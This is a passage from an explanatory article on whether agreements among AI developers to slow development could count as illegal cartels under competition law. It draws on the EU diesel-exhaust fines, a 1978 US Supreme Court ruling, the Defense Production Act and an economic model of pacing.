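A yes-or-no report would still require a limit, and competitors who agree to develop more slowly could be running a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission treated a similar agreement as one, fining Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over talks with Daimler about technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The companies could clean emissions beyond what the law required, but each learned that the others would not compete by using the technology fully. AI developers that learn how little their rivals spend on safety may likewise decide to spend no more themselves.

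Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. An American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

Supporters of pacing can reply that a cartel benefits its members at their customers' expense, whereas a safety limit protects people outside the industry. They can also point out that the law allows a good deal of cooperation on standards. In the diesel case, the Commission told the carmakers they could standardise some parts and discuss quality standards for the cleaning fluid. Agreements to limit the speed of AI development would carry less legal risk if a government authorised them. Amodei's proposal relies on governments to help with coordination, and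 the US Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, with some protection from competition law.

Government approval might resolve the legal objection to an agreement but not the economic one. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Profits alone can't show whether an agreement serves safety or protects those companies, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model companies pace exactly when doing so is profitable. The agreement's terms would be better evidence. A limit that applied only to the most advanced systems, set by a body the developers did not control, would leave smaller companies free to catch up. Restrictions on prices, hiring or ordinary products would be hard to justify on safety grounds.
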